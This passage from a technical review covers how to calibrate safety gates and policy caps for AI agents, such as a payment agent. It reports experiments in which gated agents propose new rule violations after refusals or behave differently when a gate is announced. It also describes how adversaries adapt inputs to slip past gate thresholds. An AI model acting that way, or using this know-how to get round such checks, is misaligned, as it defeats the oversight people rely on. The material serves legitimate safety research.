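The weighted method met the budget by withholding 86.4% of runs and releasing the other 13.6%. At most 8.6% of all runs were free of failures, so any gate that released 13.6% had to include runs with a failure amounting to at least 5.0% of all runs. The measured figure was 5.5%, close to that minimum, which suggests that the scores separated good runs from bad ones well. Even so, about 40% of the released runs contained a failure.

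The drift theorem probably does not certify this result. With an effective number of past runs averaging 321, 100 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence, the deduction from the budget would be 10.4 percentage points, which is more than the whole budget.

### When a log can stand in for a live test

CARB's calibration assumes that, until the gate stops the run, the agent behaves exactly as it did in the log. Yu and colleagues prove that this holds if the gate sends the agent no signal before stopping the run. If a logged run and a live run start in the same state and use the same random numbers, the agent makes the same first proposal in both, and the gate gives it the same score. If the gate lets the action through, the agent gets the same result. The same reasoning applies to each later step until the first refusal, where the live run ends and the replay cuts the log.

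The argument fails if the gate does anything earlier that the agent can notice, such as adding a warning or editing a call. It also fails if the agent can continue after a refusal, which many gates allow. The gate in *OSGuard* (2026), for agents that operate a computer, explains each refusal and lets the agent propose a revised action, up to a fixed number of retries. CORA can likewise ask a phone agent to reconsider.

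*What Can Be Enforced?* proves that a log without refusals cannot show how an agent would respond to a refusal. The proof uses two systems whose ungated runs are identical. After a refusal, one system ends the run safely and the other proposes a new violation, so no amount of ungated data is enough to distinguish them.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured the error in such predictions. Their agents used command-line tools in a sandbox, a closed test environment. An episode counted as harmful if the agent broke one of four rules, for example by using the network. For a gate that only stops the agent, replay predicted harm in 3.9% of episodes, and harm occurred in 3.0% of 1,000 live episodes. The difference was within the researchers' preset margin of three percentage points.

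They then studied two gates that refuse an action and allow up to two retries, using a log of 7,200 ungated episodes. From the log, they could only bound the harm rate between 24.4% and 34.5% for the more lenient gate, and between 10.0% and 45.1% for the stricter one. The lower bounds assume that the agent gives up after a refusal, and the upper bounds assume that it breaks a rule whenever a refusal leaves it another step. In live runs, the harm rates were 28.8% with the lenient gate and 16.5% with the stricter one. Both gates therefore reduced harm from the ungated level of about 34%, but by less than they would have if every refusal had ended the run.

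Counting each retry as a stop would have put harm at about 24% for the lenient gate and 10% for the other, 4.3 and 6.5 percentage points too low. Zhao and colleagues had decided to approve a gate only if the evidence showed harm of at most 25%. If they had taken the 24% figure at face value, they would have approved the lenient gate, which the live runs ruled out.

As an alternative to a full live test, Zhao and colleagues saved the state of the sandbox before high-scoring steps and later restarted only the episodes that each gate would have blocked. This predicted harm of 27.9% and 15.8% for the two gates, close to the live results, with half the agent calls of a live test large enough to decide on both. The method requires restoring the agent's surroundings accurately, which a firm can do for a sandbox but hardly for its suppliers' inboxes.

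The uncertainty grows with the length of a run, because each extra step is another chance for a refusal. In a log with up to 40 steps per episode, the share of episodes that a retry gate would leave untouched fell from 77% after the first step to 57% after the last. Based on the log alone, the harm rate with the gate could then be anywhere from 4.3% to 47.3%. The agent may also behave differently if it knows that a gate exists. When Zhao and colleagues announced a stopping gate in the agent's instructions, the share of aborted runs was seven percentage points higher than with the same gate unannounced.

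The log has to record when harm occurred, even for a silent stopping gate. With a harm record for every step of 300 episodes, Zhao and colleagues could certify that at most 6.4% of episodes would contain harm under the gate. With only a yes or no for each episode, the limit rose to 15.9%, because the log didn't show whether the harm came before or after the gate would have stopped the run.

The calculation also leaves out what happens after the stop. In the test where replay predicted harm in 3.9% of episodes, the gate would have stopped 37.2% of episodes before any harm. If whoever took over these tasks did harm in about 16% of them, total harm would reach 10%.

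### Gates that ask the agent to try again

Refusals can also lead to harm that would not have happened otherwise. *What Can Be Enforced?* compares runs of the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. With one judge model, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. With another, the counts were 29 and 22, so the gate had no clear net benefit. Some of these differences may be due to ordinary variation between runs, but a log of ungated runs could not have shown any attack that succeeded only with the gate.

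*AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned guardrails for a coding agent. Reviewers found that in 55 of 300 runs, the agent failed to do harmless work it could have done. According to the paper, the main remaining problem is getting the agent to continue safely after a guardrail intervenes, instead of giving up too early.

A retry gate is therefore harder to calibrate than a stopping gate. Each threshold can produce its own distribution of runs, so the firm needs recorded or restarted episodes for every threshold it wants to consider. The loss may also not be monotone. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues require monotonicity only in expectation, which a retry gate might satisfy, but their method still needs the loss of every calibration case at every threshold.

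The proof for stopping gates suggests a simpler design. The firm can fix the retry rule in advance, treat it as part of the agent, and add a separate gate that only stops the run. It would record the calibration episodes with the retry rule on and the stopping gate off. Replay is then valid again, because the log contains the agent's real responses to refusals and the stopping gate doesn't affect the run until it ends it. If future episodes are exchangeable with the recorded ones, the guarantee covers the whole system, including the retries.

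This works only if the agent, its instructions and the retry rule are the same as during recording. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their agent's model and reran 99 logged episodes, the new model reproduced none of them.

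## Experiments in which the agent's policy changes

The replacement model in Zhao and colleagues' test repeated none of the logged runs, but a firm can still use old cases to learn about a new model. If the new policy proposes payments to new suppliers three times as often as the old one, each past payment of that kind can count three times. Old cases are harder to use when the agent keeps learning, because the firm may then be evaluating the agent on the same cases it learned from.

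Suppose the firm retrains its payment agent every month on the outcomes of earlier payments. The agent learns that early payment earns discounts, so it proposes more early payments, including some to suppliers whose payments it used to leave to staff. Those proposals become next month's training data. A given payment is as likely to do harm as before, but the old data has changed the mix of payments.

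Researchers have studied this loop mostly in protein design and in algorithms that choose which data to label next. In both settings they can often compute how likely the algorithm was to make each choice, which they can rarely do for an office agent.

### A model that chooses its own test cases

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) named this situation feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. The past inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and each has a measured outcome. These data determine the distribution from which the next input is drawn, but the relationship between input and outcome stays fixed. In ordinary covariate shift, the new distribution does not depend on the past data.

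In the paper's main example, an engineer measures the brightness of a few hundred fluorescent proteins, trains a model on them and uses it to find a brighter one. The model tends to pick proteins whose brightness it overestimates, so its errors on past proteins are of little use for estimating its error on the new one. The engineer wants an interval that contains the true brightness with 90% probability.

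The solution reweights the past cases. Take the past cases and the new one together as a set, and ask how likely each of them was to come last. If case i had come last, the algorithm would have trained on all the others, including the case that really was new, and would then have chosen input xᵢ. The chance of this is proportional to

p̃(xᵢ; all other cases) / p(xᵢ),

where p is the old distribution of inputs and p̃(·; D) is the distribution from which the algorithm draws after training on data D. The link from inputs to outcomes contributes the same factor for every case, so it cancels. With these weights in place of equal ones, the interval has its guarantee again, for any model and any number of cases.

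The method takes a lot of computation because the new protein's brightness is still unknown, so it tries every value on a grid and, for each value, retrains the model once per case. For some simple models, such as linear ones, one round of retraining covers the whole grid. A firm with plenty of data can avoid the repeated retraining by training the agent on one part of the data and calibrating on another. The new policy then doesn't depend on the calibration cases, so the ordinary weights for covariate shift are enough.

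Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on a dataset with measurements for all 8,192 combinations of two parent proteins that differ at 13 positions, so they could look up the true brightness of any protein the algorithm designed. They trained on 96, 192 or 384 proteins and varied how strongly the algorithm favoured high predictions, with 2,000 trials per setting. On the data for blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never rose above 92.4%, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary. But when the algorithm strongly favoured high predictions and had little training data, many intervals spanned the entire range of brightness in the dataset, which made them valid but uninformative for the engineer.

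A second test used more than eight million measured variants of a virus shell protein and a separate calibration set. Coverage was again close to 90%. At the most aggressive setting, more than 17% of the designed proteins got infinite intervals because the old data contained almost no information about them. Such intervals preserve the guarantee in the same way as a gate that withholds everything.

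### Many rounds of learning

An agent that learns every month goes through this loop repeatedly. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to many steps. Each new input may depend on everything that came before, but the link from input to outcome remains fixed.

The weights now have to account for the order of the cases. Suppose the agent starts with a random case A, chooses B after learning from A, and chooses C after learning from both. The probability of this order is p(A) × p(B | A) × p(C | A, B). If B had come first, the agent would have learned from B before choosing A, and that order may have a very different probability. The weight of C is the probability that it came last, which is the sum of the probabilities of the two orders that end in C, divided by the total for all six orders. If the cases came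 in random order, as in a shuffled deck, all six orders would be equally likely and C would get a weight of one third.

This calculation works for any joint distribution that has a density, which is the claim in the paper's title. It still requires assumptions, because it uses the relative probability of every possible order of the data, which is unknown in most applications. A learning agent is an exception, because the unknown link from inputs to outcomes cancels and only the agent's own choice probabilities remain.

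The other obstacle is the number of possible orders of the cases, which is about 10⁴³ for 32 starting cases and five later ones. If the starting cases are independent and the model doesn't depend on the order of its training data, the calculation needs only about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues reduce this further by accounting only for the most recent steps. With two steps, about 1,300 terms remain, but the weights are then estimates and the exact guarantee no longer applies.

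In the fluorescent protein experiments, with 32 starting cases and a linear model, the estimated two-step weights kept coverage, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, above the target in all five rounds. Equal weights did not keep coverage above the target, and with weights designed for a single round, coverage fell below it in rounds two to four. With a small neural network and ten rounds, three or four steps of history were enough to maintain coverage, though some intervals were again infinitely wide.

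In a longer test, an algorithm chose 70 cases to label, one at a time, always favouring those it was most uncertain about. Weights based on three steps kept coverage at the target on every dataset. Equal weights, one-round weights and a method that adjusts its intervals after each mistake all fell short. In further experiments, Prinster and colleagues limited how far the algorithm could shift its choices, which kept the intervals finite without losing coverage. A firm that wants useful guarantees may therefore have to restrain the agent and decide by how much.

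### Choosing a policy by its own results

The obvious way to choose a policy is to estimate the harm of several and deploy the least cautious one that looks safe. Fannjiang and colleagues similarly suggest using their intervals to compare several settings of the design algorithm and pick one that combines high predictions with acceptable uncertainty. For the virus protein, they consider the fourth or fifth of seven settings a reasonable compromise.

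The guarantee covers each setting only if the engineer fixed it beforehand. The weights describe how the algorithm's choices depend on the data, but they don't account for a person who looks at the intervals and then changes the algorithm. In principle, the weights could include that person's rule for making changes, but then the intervals would depend on the weights, the weights on the chosen policy, and the policy on the intervals. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Prinster and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to combine conformal intervals with automated search ran into this circular dependence.

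Selecting among many unsafe policies adds harm in the same way as searching through many unsafe thresholds. Suppose a firm has a harm budget of 3% and 20 candidate policies, each of which does harm in 5% of its actions. The firm tests each candidate on a separate set of 200 cases. A single candidate has only a 6% chance of passing the standard conformal rule, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 72%. If the firm deploys a candidate that passes, and otherwise keeps an old policy that does harm in 1% of actions, the expected harm rate is 3.9%, which exceeds the budget.

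When someone picks the option that looks best, chance tends to have made it look better than it is. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. The problem gets worse with more candidates, and an agent that improves through training is in effect searching a very large number of them.

### A cap on how far the agent may depart from its old behaviour

Conformal policy control makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. The method needs a safe policy π₀ whose true harm rate is within the budget, labelled cases from that policy, and an optimised policy π that may come from any kind of training. It does not choose between the two. Instead it builds a range of policies in between:

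π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), β π₀(a | x) ).

Here x is the situation, a is an action, and β is a cap. If the optimised policy gives an action more than β times the probability that the safe policy does, the method cuts that probability to β times the safe policy's value. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the optimised policy.

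Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action, such as paying an unfamiliar account, 2% of the time, and the optimised policy does so 20% of the time. Half of the risky actions do harm and the ordinary ones never do, so the harm rate is 1% for the safe policy and 10% for the optimised one. For any cap β between 0.82 and 10, the clipped probabilities before rescaling are 0.02β for the risky action and 0.80 for the ordinary one.

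| Cap β | Share of risky actions | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (safe policy) | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 2.55 | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 10 (optimised policy) | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With a 3% budget, risky actions may make up 6% of the total. Solving 0.02β / (0.02β + 0.80) = 0.06 gives β ≈ 2.55. The agent may then take risky actions three times as often as before, which is more than 2.55 times because the rescaling raises all probabilities.

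The agent can choose actions by rejection sampling, without computing the rescaled probabilities. It draws an action from the optimised policy, accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π), and otherwise draws again. In the example, it accepts every ordinary action and about 26% of the risky ones, so it needs fewer than 1.2 draws per action on average. It could also draw from the safe policy, but it would then reject most of the ordinary actions and need three draws per action.

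Policy control changes how often the agent takes each kind of action, but the agent always executes some action. The average loss is therefore the harm rate among executed actions. An ordinary gate, which evaluates one proposed action and can withhold it, does not bound this rate.

### Finding the cap from a limited number of cases

The firm does not know that half of the risky actions do harm, so it has to find the cap from past cases of the safe policy. It weights each case by π_β/π₀, which is how many times more common the case's action would become. As in ordinary conformal risk control, an imaginary harmful case stands in for the next action. Since nobody knows what that action will be, the imaginary case gets the largest weight any action could have.

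Prinster and colleagues start with a small cap β, which keeps the policy close to the safe one, and raise it step by step until the weighted harm, including the imaginary case, exceeds the budget. The direction matters because harm need not rise steadily with β. The optimised policy may cause less of one kind of harm and more of another. A search down from a large β could also stop at a policy that is far from the safe one and looks safe by luck, and it would start where the weights are most uneven and the estimates least reliable.

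If the firm has 1,000 cases in the expected proportions, with 20 risky actions, ten of them harmful, the imaginary case lowers the cap from 2.55 to about 2.31. With 100 cases, including two risky actions, one of them harmful, the cap falls to 1.26, and the agent may take risky actions only about one and a half times as often as before. With a 1% budget and 99 cases, all harmless, the rule permits only the safe policy. With 999 harmless cases instead, no action may become more than about ten times as common.

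The result still depends heavily on chance, because the safe policy takes few risky actions and so gives the firm little data about them. If only six of the 20 risky actions in the calibration data had done harm, the cap would be 3.77 and the true harm rate 4.3%. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

The theorem states that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in the cap when someone swaps one calibration case for another. As in generalised conformal risk control, from the same paper, the extra term allows for the fact that the result of the search depends on which case happened to come last. This is how the theorem can cover a policy that the firm picked by looking at the data.

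Unlike in that method, the loss can jump here, because the cap changes the policy and not the loss of each action. Prinster and colleagues prove that raising the cap by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. This smoothness follows from how they build the policies, so the firm doesn't have to assume anything about how harm arises.

The cap's stability is still an assumption, though a more plausible one with more data. In the example with 1,000 cases, leaving out one harmful case raises the cap by about 10%. Since harmful cases carry only about 3% of the total weight, the average change is well below 1%, and the bound exceeds the budget by less than a percentage point. With 100 cases, leaving out the only harmful one more than doubles the cap, and the extra term is about as large as the 3% budget.

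### Three simulated tests of the cap

The first test concerns an algorithm that chooses which records to label. Prinster and colleagues used data on a robot arm, noise from aircraft wings and medical spending. They stipulated that unusual records were likely to be "infeasible", their stand-in for harm. The algorithm tended to choose records it was uncertain about, which made it more likely to select infeasible ones. The cap kept violations within the 20% budget on all three datasets while the model's predictions improved.

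On some datasets, the capped algorithm ended with better predictions than the uncapped one. Prinster and colleagues suggest that it used its choices more efficiently by avoiding infeasible records. But they had also given those records noisier labels, which favours any policy that avoids them. The test was also small. Each run had ten rounds and began with about ten calibration cases, so the imaginary case alone used up roughly nine percentage points of the budget at the start.

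The second test is closer to how a language-model agent would be used. The task was to improve strings of 32 symbols, scored by an artificial function that imitates the design of biological molecules. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols are forbidden, and a string containing one is infeasible and worthless. The safe policy was a language model with 14 million parameters, trained on examples from an earlier search that produced about 100,000 scored strings. Over 20 rounds, the researchers retrained the model to prefer high-scoring strings, deliberately using a training method known to produce many infeasible outputs.

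Without a cap, the share of infeasible strings quickly rose above 80%. This shows the danger in the loop, since the model had started from mostly sound behaviour and nobody had attacked it or changed its task. With the cap, the infeasible share followed the chosen budget, and the scores still improved over the rounds.

The capped model slightly outperformed the uncapped one only at budgets above 60%. Such a budget allows most outputs to be infeasible. That can be sensible in a simulated laboratory, where an infeasible string wastes one evaluation, but not for an agent that makes payments. The result supports only the claim that preventing some failures helps when failures are so common that they slow down learning. It gives no reason to expect that a 1% budget would improve an agent's performance.

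The third test compared the cap with an existing method for optimisation under unknown constraints, on an artificial problem with two variables. With a limit of 40% on the harm rate, the capped version stayed well below the limit at all three settings of the search, while the existing method exceeded it at all three. Rewards were similar or somewhat better with the cap. The clearest practical advantage of the cap is that users can directly set the harm rate they will accept, whereas the existing method's settings had no direct connection to a harm rate. Methods that keep a new policy close to an old one are common in machine learning, but users must find out by trial and error which distance corresponds to which harm rate.

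### Would it work for a language-model agent?

The theorem assumes exact weights, but the algorithm estimates them. It treats all past cases as independent draws from the average of the earlier policies, which avoids the sum over orders. It also uses the largest weight in a sample of possible actions in place of the true maximum. The largest weight in a sample can't exceed the true maximum, so this second shortcut tends to make the cap too loose. The errors from these shortcuts appear to have been small in the simulated tests, but they could be much larger for rare and expensive actions, which a sample can easily miss.

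The firm also needs the probability of each action under both policies. It can compute these probabilities for a model it runs itself, but providers of commercial models often don't disclose them. Even with full access, it is not obvious what counts as the action, because many wordings of a tool call have the same effect and a model may write pages of reasoning before the call.

If the firm treats the whole text as the action, the ratios become extreme. Suppose a text has 500 tokens, the word fragments that language models write, and the retrained model gives each one a probability 2% higher than the old model did. The ratio for the whole text is then 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. With a cap of 2.55, the agent would accept this text about once in 8,000 draws, although the two models barely differ at any single token. The strings in the simulated test had only 32 symbols.

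Grouping the actions avoids this problem. The firm could run both models on the same invoices and count how often each proposes to pay a registered supplier, pay a new one or refer the invoice to a human. But the weights are correct only if payments within a group are equally likely to cause harm under both models. Retraining can easily change that, for example if the new model also pays new suppliers whose invoices the old one would have referred to a human.

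The same difficulty arises in longer tasks, where the ratio for a run is the product of the ratios at each step. The accounting program's replies cancel as long as it responds to the same action in the same way. With a 1% budget and 999 harmless runs, the limit of about ten applies to this product, so over six steps each action could become only about 1.5 times as likely on average.

The method also can't allow any action that the safe policy never takes. Suppose a firm's safe policy is to pass every payment to a human. The probability of an autonomous payment is then zero, and so is the cap, which is β times that probability. To use policy control, the firm would first have to let the agent make some payments on its own and record the results. The firm could then use the cap to gradually increase the share of payments the agent makes on its own. This seems a reasonable way to extend an agent's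 authority, but the first autonomous payments need some other justification.

Finally, the guarantee requires the situations the agent meets to keep coming from the same distribution. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge this and advise recalibrating if the situations begin to shift. The firm can see from the agent's action probabilities how the agent's own behaviour has changed, but not whether suppliers have started sending invoices sooner because the agent now pays early, or whether thieves have noticed that it has begun to pay unfamiliar accounts.

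## Experiments in which other people and agents react

Suppose 5% of proposed payments are harmful and 20% of these pass the gate, so the executed-harm rate is 1%. Thieves then rewrite their invoices until 80% of the harmful payments pass, which raises the rate to 4%. The agent, the scorer and the threshold have not changed, but a payment with a low score is now much more likely to do harm, so reweighting old cases cannot correct for the change. The total variation bound still holds, but here it would add at least three percentage points to the budget.

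### Why recalibrating once may not be enough

The firm could label some recent payments and recalibrate, but whether that works depends on how the thieves respond to the new threshold. Suppose the original scores of harmful payments are spread evenly between 0.50 and 1, and the threshold is 0.60. Thieves can lower a score by up to 0.30, but they lower it only when this gets the payment through, and only as far as the threshold. Four fifths of the harmful payments then pass, because their original scores are 0.90 or lower.

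In the new data, the rewritten payments all score 0.60. A threshold of 0.59 would have stopped them all and let through harmful payments in only 0.9% of proposals, so calibration picks 0.59. The thieves now aim for 0.59, and the harm rate is 3.9%. Each further recalibration lowers the threshold by 0.01 and harm by 0.1 percentage points. Ignoring sampling error, the firm has to recalibrate 30 times in all before it reaches 0.30, the threshold at which harm is 1% even after the thieves have adapted. Each recalibration uses up-to-date data, but those data show how thieves behaved under the previous threshold.

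### Loosening the gate in guarded steps

In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) start with a gate so strict that it lets no harm through, then loosen it in steps small enough to allow for how other people and agents react. Predictions are "performative" when they influence the outcomes they predict, as a bank's credit scores do.

Write R(s, t) for the executed-harm rate when people have adapted to threshold s but the gate applies threshold t. The firm wants to know R(t, t), the rate after people have adapted to the new threshold. Before deploying t, it can only estimate R(s, t) from data recorded under the old threshold s. The key assumption limits the difference that adaptation can make:

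|R(s, t) − R(s′, t)| ≤ γ |s − s′|.

The paper states this as a limit on how far the distribution of losses can move. The limit reduces to the line above when the loss is 0 or 1. Changes in the data that don't affect harm don't count toward it, so this γ can be much smaller than a similar bound on the total variation distance.

In each round, the firm labels n cases recorded under the current threshold s and moves to the highest threshold t that satisfies

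R̂(s, t) + c + g (t − s) ≤ α.

Here R̂(s, t) is the harm rate measured in those cases, c allows for sampling error, and g is a guard against the reaction. The firm must set g to at least γ. The procedure ends when a step is too small to justify another round.

The safety proof is one chain of inequalities:

R(t, t) ≤ R(s, t) + γ (t − s) ≤ R̂(s, t) + c + g (t − s) ≤ α.

The first step is the assumption about adaptation. The second can fail only if the sample was misleading. The procedure allows a total probability δ for this and divides it among the largest possible number of rounds. Harm therefore stays within budget in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, both right after a change and once people have adapted to it. The theorem also guarantees that the final threshold leaves at most a small part of the budget unused, with the limit chosen by the user in advance.

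In the example with the thieves, γ is 0.1, because raising the threshold by 0.01 adds 0.1 percentage points of harm. The firm starts with a threshold of 0.20, where even rewritten invoices fail. The first batch of data contains no harmful payment that scores below 0.50, so ordinary calibration would raise the threshold to 0.60 and lead to 4% harm. With a guard of 0.1, the procedure stops at 0.30 and harm settles at 1%. If the firm had guessed 0.05, the threshold would have risen to 0.40 and harm to 2%. A guess of 0.2 would have been safe but slower, with a first step to 0.25 and smaller and smaller steps after that.

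The thieves' behavior technically violates the assumption. When the gate tightens from 0.60 to 0.59, their adaptation adds three percentage points of harm, however small the change in the threshold. But the proof uses the assumption only for steps that loosen the gate, and the assumption holds for those steps, which is a good reason to start with a strict gate and loosen it.

### The credit-default experiment

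Li and colleagues tested the procedure on historical records from a credit-scoring competition. A model predicts whether an applicant will fall seriously behind on payments. The gate approves low-risk applications automatically and refers the others to a human. The researchers simulated the applicants' reaction by lowering an applicant's predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that would get the applicant approved.

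The simulation used a budget of 30%, 2,000 labelled cases per round and 1,000 random splits of the data. Harm stayed within budget with guards of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and whenever the guard was at least 1.38, the researchers' upper bound for γ. The share of runs that ended outside the intended range passed the permitted 10% only when the guard was somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. The calculated bound was thus several times larger than necessary in this simulation, which slowed the procedure but did not make it less safe.

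Li and colleagues had balanced the data so that more than 40% of applicants were bad risks. In a second test they kept the natural rate of 6.4%, simulated losses between 0 and 1, and limited the average of the worst tenth of losses to 0.25. This limit is loose. It lets the gate approve a bad risk in about 5% of all applications, so the gate has to stop only about a fifth of the bad risks. The applicants were also less strategic than the thieves above. They always lowered their predicted risk by the full 0.3, even when less would have been enough, so they did not bunch just below the threshold.

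A 1% budget would take far more data. If the firm wants a final harm rate of at least 0.5%, accepts a 10% chance of failure and allows for up to 100 rounds, the allowance for sampling error alone requires more than 17,000 labelled cases per round. The firm also has to collect these cases after people have finished adapting to the current threshold. If it loosens the gate before the thieves have worked out how to pass it, the measured harm is too low and the guard does not correct for this. The theory treats behaviour as a function of the threshold, so it doesn't cover a thief who finds a new trick while the threshold stays the same.

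### Reactions too strong for any method

A firm may also retrain its scorer on the new behaviour, and people then react to the new scorer. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study which guarantees are possible once further retraining no longer changes the predictor. They measure the strength of the reaction by L, the largest change in the data distribution (in total variation distance) per unit of change in the predictor.

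If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee valid and informative predictions in every such environment, however much data it uses. Suppose that a predicted default probability of θ causes people to default with probability θ + ε in one world and θ − ε in another. In the first world, retraining pushes the prediction up until almost everyone defaults, and in the second it pushes the prediction down until almost nobody does. For any prediction, the default probabilities in the two worlds differ by at most 2ε. For any fixed number of cases, there is an ε so small that the bank cannot tell from the cases which world it is in.

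When L is below 1, guarantees are possible but require about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is four times as much at L = 0.5 and a hundred times as much at L = 0.9. In the paper's lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of default, multiplied by the highest concentration of applicants at any credit score. If a loan changes that probability by 0.2 and the concentration is 3, L is 0.6 and the bank needs about six times as much data.

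The impossibility result does not rule out performative risk control. A gate can always withhold everything, an option the result excludes as uninformative, and it can keep its scorer fixed instead of retraining it until the environment settles.

### A safety margin that changes the pedestrian

The same loop arises in planning routes for robots and self-driving cars. A car predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps a safety margin around it. The margin determines the car's plan, the plan affects how the pedestrian walks, and the pedestrian's departures from the predicted path determine how large the margin has to be. Engineers therefore cannot use data from a slow, distant car to certify the margin for a car that passes close by.

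Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break the loop in much the same way as performative risk control does. The car starts with a margin r large enough to be safe. It drives the same plan many times, and each run gets a score, the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any moment. Calibration on these scores gives q, the margin that the current plan needs. Before changing the plan, the method adds a bound on the pedestrian's reaction to the change:

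new margin = q + κ × |new margin − r|.

The constant κ is how much the car's plan changes when the margin changes, multiplied by how far the pedestrian's path can move when the plan changes. Suppose the old margin is 2 metres, the margin needed according to the data is 1 metre, and κ is 0.25. The new margin is then 1.2 metres. It is 0.8 metres smaller than the old one, so the pedestrian may deviate by up to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 metres more than in the data.

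The guarantee applies to each new plan before the car uses it. With high probability over the calibration data, the pedestrian stays within the margin in at least a chosen share of runs, such as 90%. The formula has a solution whenever κ is below 1. The theorem requires κ to be below one third for the margins to converge to a stable value, because each round multiplies the distance from that value by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), apart from sampling error. This factor is two thirds at κ = 0.25 and reaches 1 at κ = 1/3.

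Finding κ is the difficult part, because a worst-case bound compounds over time. If each step can enlarge an existing deviation by 5%, the deviation can grow more than elevenfold over 50 steps. The researchers also allow κ to be estimated from data, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the estimate.

In the simulated car test, with a 90% target and 1,000 runs per round, the guarded margin shrank and settled at about 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed within it often enough to meet the target. Calibrating once gave a margin of about 0.54, and the pedestrian left it in nearly every run. Recalibrating each round without the extra allowance failed almost as badly in the early rounds and recovered once the margin stopped changing. The predictor omitted the pedestrian's reaction by design, so some failure was inevitable. The simulated pedestrian also moves away from the car, so leaving the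 margin was often harmless.

A second test put one quadcopter among five others. The margin fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre over five rounds, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. But all the methods, including ordinary calibration, avoided collisions in every run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say this is because the other quadcopters were trained to avoid collisions with cooperative neighbours, so they hardly reacted to the changes. The test used κ = 0.6, which is too high for the convergence theorem to apply, although the margin did settle. The method also took the largest of five separate 90% margins, which covers each neighbour 90% of the time, but in the worst case at least one of the five could leave its margin in half of the runs.

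### Guarantees that apply only after convergence

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate repeatedly without an allowance for the reaction. They start with no margin, collect runs, calibrate, and move most of the way to the new margin. If a change in behaviour always leads to a smaller change in the next round, the process converges to a point where the margin fits the behaviour it produces. The guarantee holds at that point but does not cover the earlier rounds.

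In a simulation, three vehicles all used calibrated margins, and a miss meant that a vehicle's actual position lay outside the predicted region. A version that also retrained the predictor had miss rates of 71%, 27%, 12% and 7% over four rounds, against a target of 10%. Exceeding the target for three rounds is acceptable in a simulator, but a firm could hardly do the same with real payments to reach a safe fourth round.

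The version without retraining ended slightly above the target, at 11%. When Binny and Dixit ran it past the stopping point, the margins started changing again, so the balance it had reached was apparently unstable. A rule that stops when two successive margins are similar can therefore stop too early.

The loop can occur without other agents. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the guarded margin to controllers that keep a machine in a safe region or steer it to a stable state. The controller relies on an imperfect model of the machine, whose errors depend on where the controller steers.

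In one example in that paper, ordinary calibration leads to failure in every run. The machine responds to steering in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts, and the controller never leaves the safe region during calibration. The calibrated margin then makes the controller steer harder in the direction that the model predicts will lead away from the edge, which drives the machine over the edge.

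The table compares how often behaviour or model error exceeded the calibrated margin in these simulations. The last column shows results for the method that adds an allowance for the effect of the next change.

| Test | Permitted | Calibrated once | Recalibrated repeatedly | Recalibrated with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 10% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% in early rounds, lower later | Within 10% |
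| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | Not tested |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | Not tested |
| Robot in a maze, no other agents | 10% | 33.2% | 12.8% | 0.2% |

Margins based on old calibration data can be too wide or too narrow. With two vehicles, only one of which used calibrated margins, the margins from a single calibration were far too wide, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. Trips succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 96.5% after repeated recalibration. With three vehicles, the margins from a single calibration were far too narrow.

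Errors that exceeded the margin usually did not cause an accident. In the three-vehicle test, single calibration missed its target by 30 percentage points, but the collision rate was only 2.3%. In the maze, all three calibrated methods avoided every obstacle. The margins were set for errors in the worst direction, and most real errors were in other directions. Designers of a payment gate cannot rely on this, because thieves look for the errors that do harm.

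### What an office agent would need

In the credit, vehicle and quadcopter experiments, the researchers chose or trained the formulas and programs that produced the reactions. To use these methods for a language-model agent, a firm would need a measured upper bound on how much more harm passes a gate when users, websites and attackers adapt to a change in that gate. Recorded attacks, such as those in the calibration data of Rahman and colleagues, give only a lower bound.

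A firm could probably measure how employees and suppliers react to the threshold. It could set different thresholds in randomly chosen branch offices, wait a few months, and compare how much harm a single fixed threshold would let through in each office's data. This would show, for example, whether staff check invoices less carefully when the gate sends them fewer questions. The method works much less well for thieves, who can use a trick learned at one office on all the others. The offices would then look alike, and the firm would wrongly conclude that the reaction was small.

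Where the firm cannot measure the reaction, it can limit the damage with a fixed rule. Suppose a rule outside the agent allows at most five automatic payments to new suppliers per 1,000 proposals and sends the rest to a human. These automatic payments can then add at most 0.5 percentage points to the executed-harm rate, however well thieves rewrite their invoices. But once five have gone through, harmless payments to new suppliers also have to wait for a human, and a thief can deliberately use up the allowance by sending many invoices.

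## Experiments on live streams with continuing feedback

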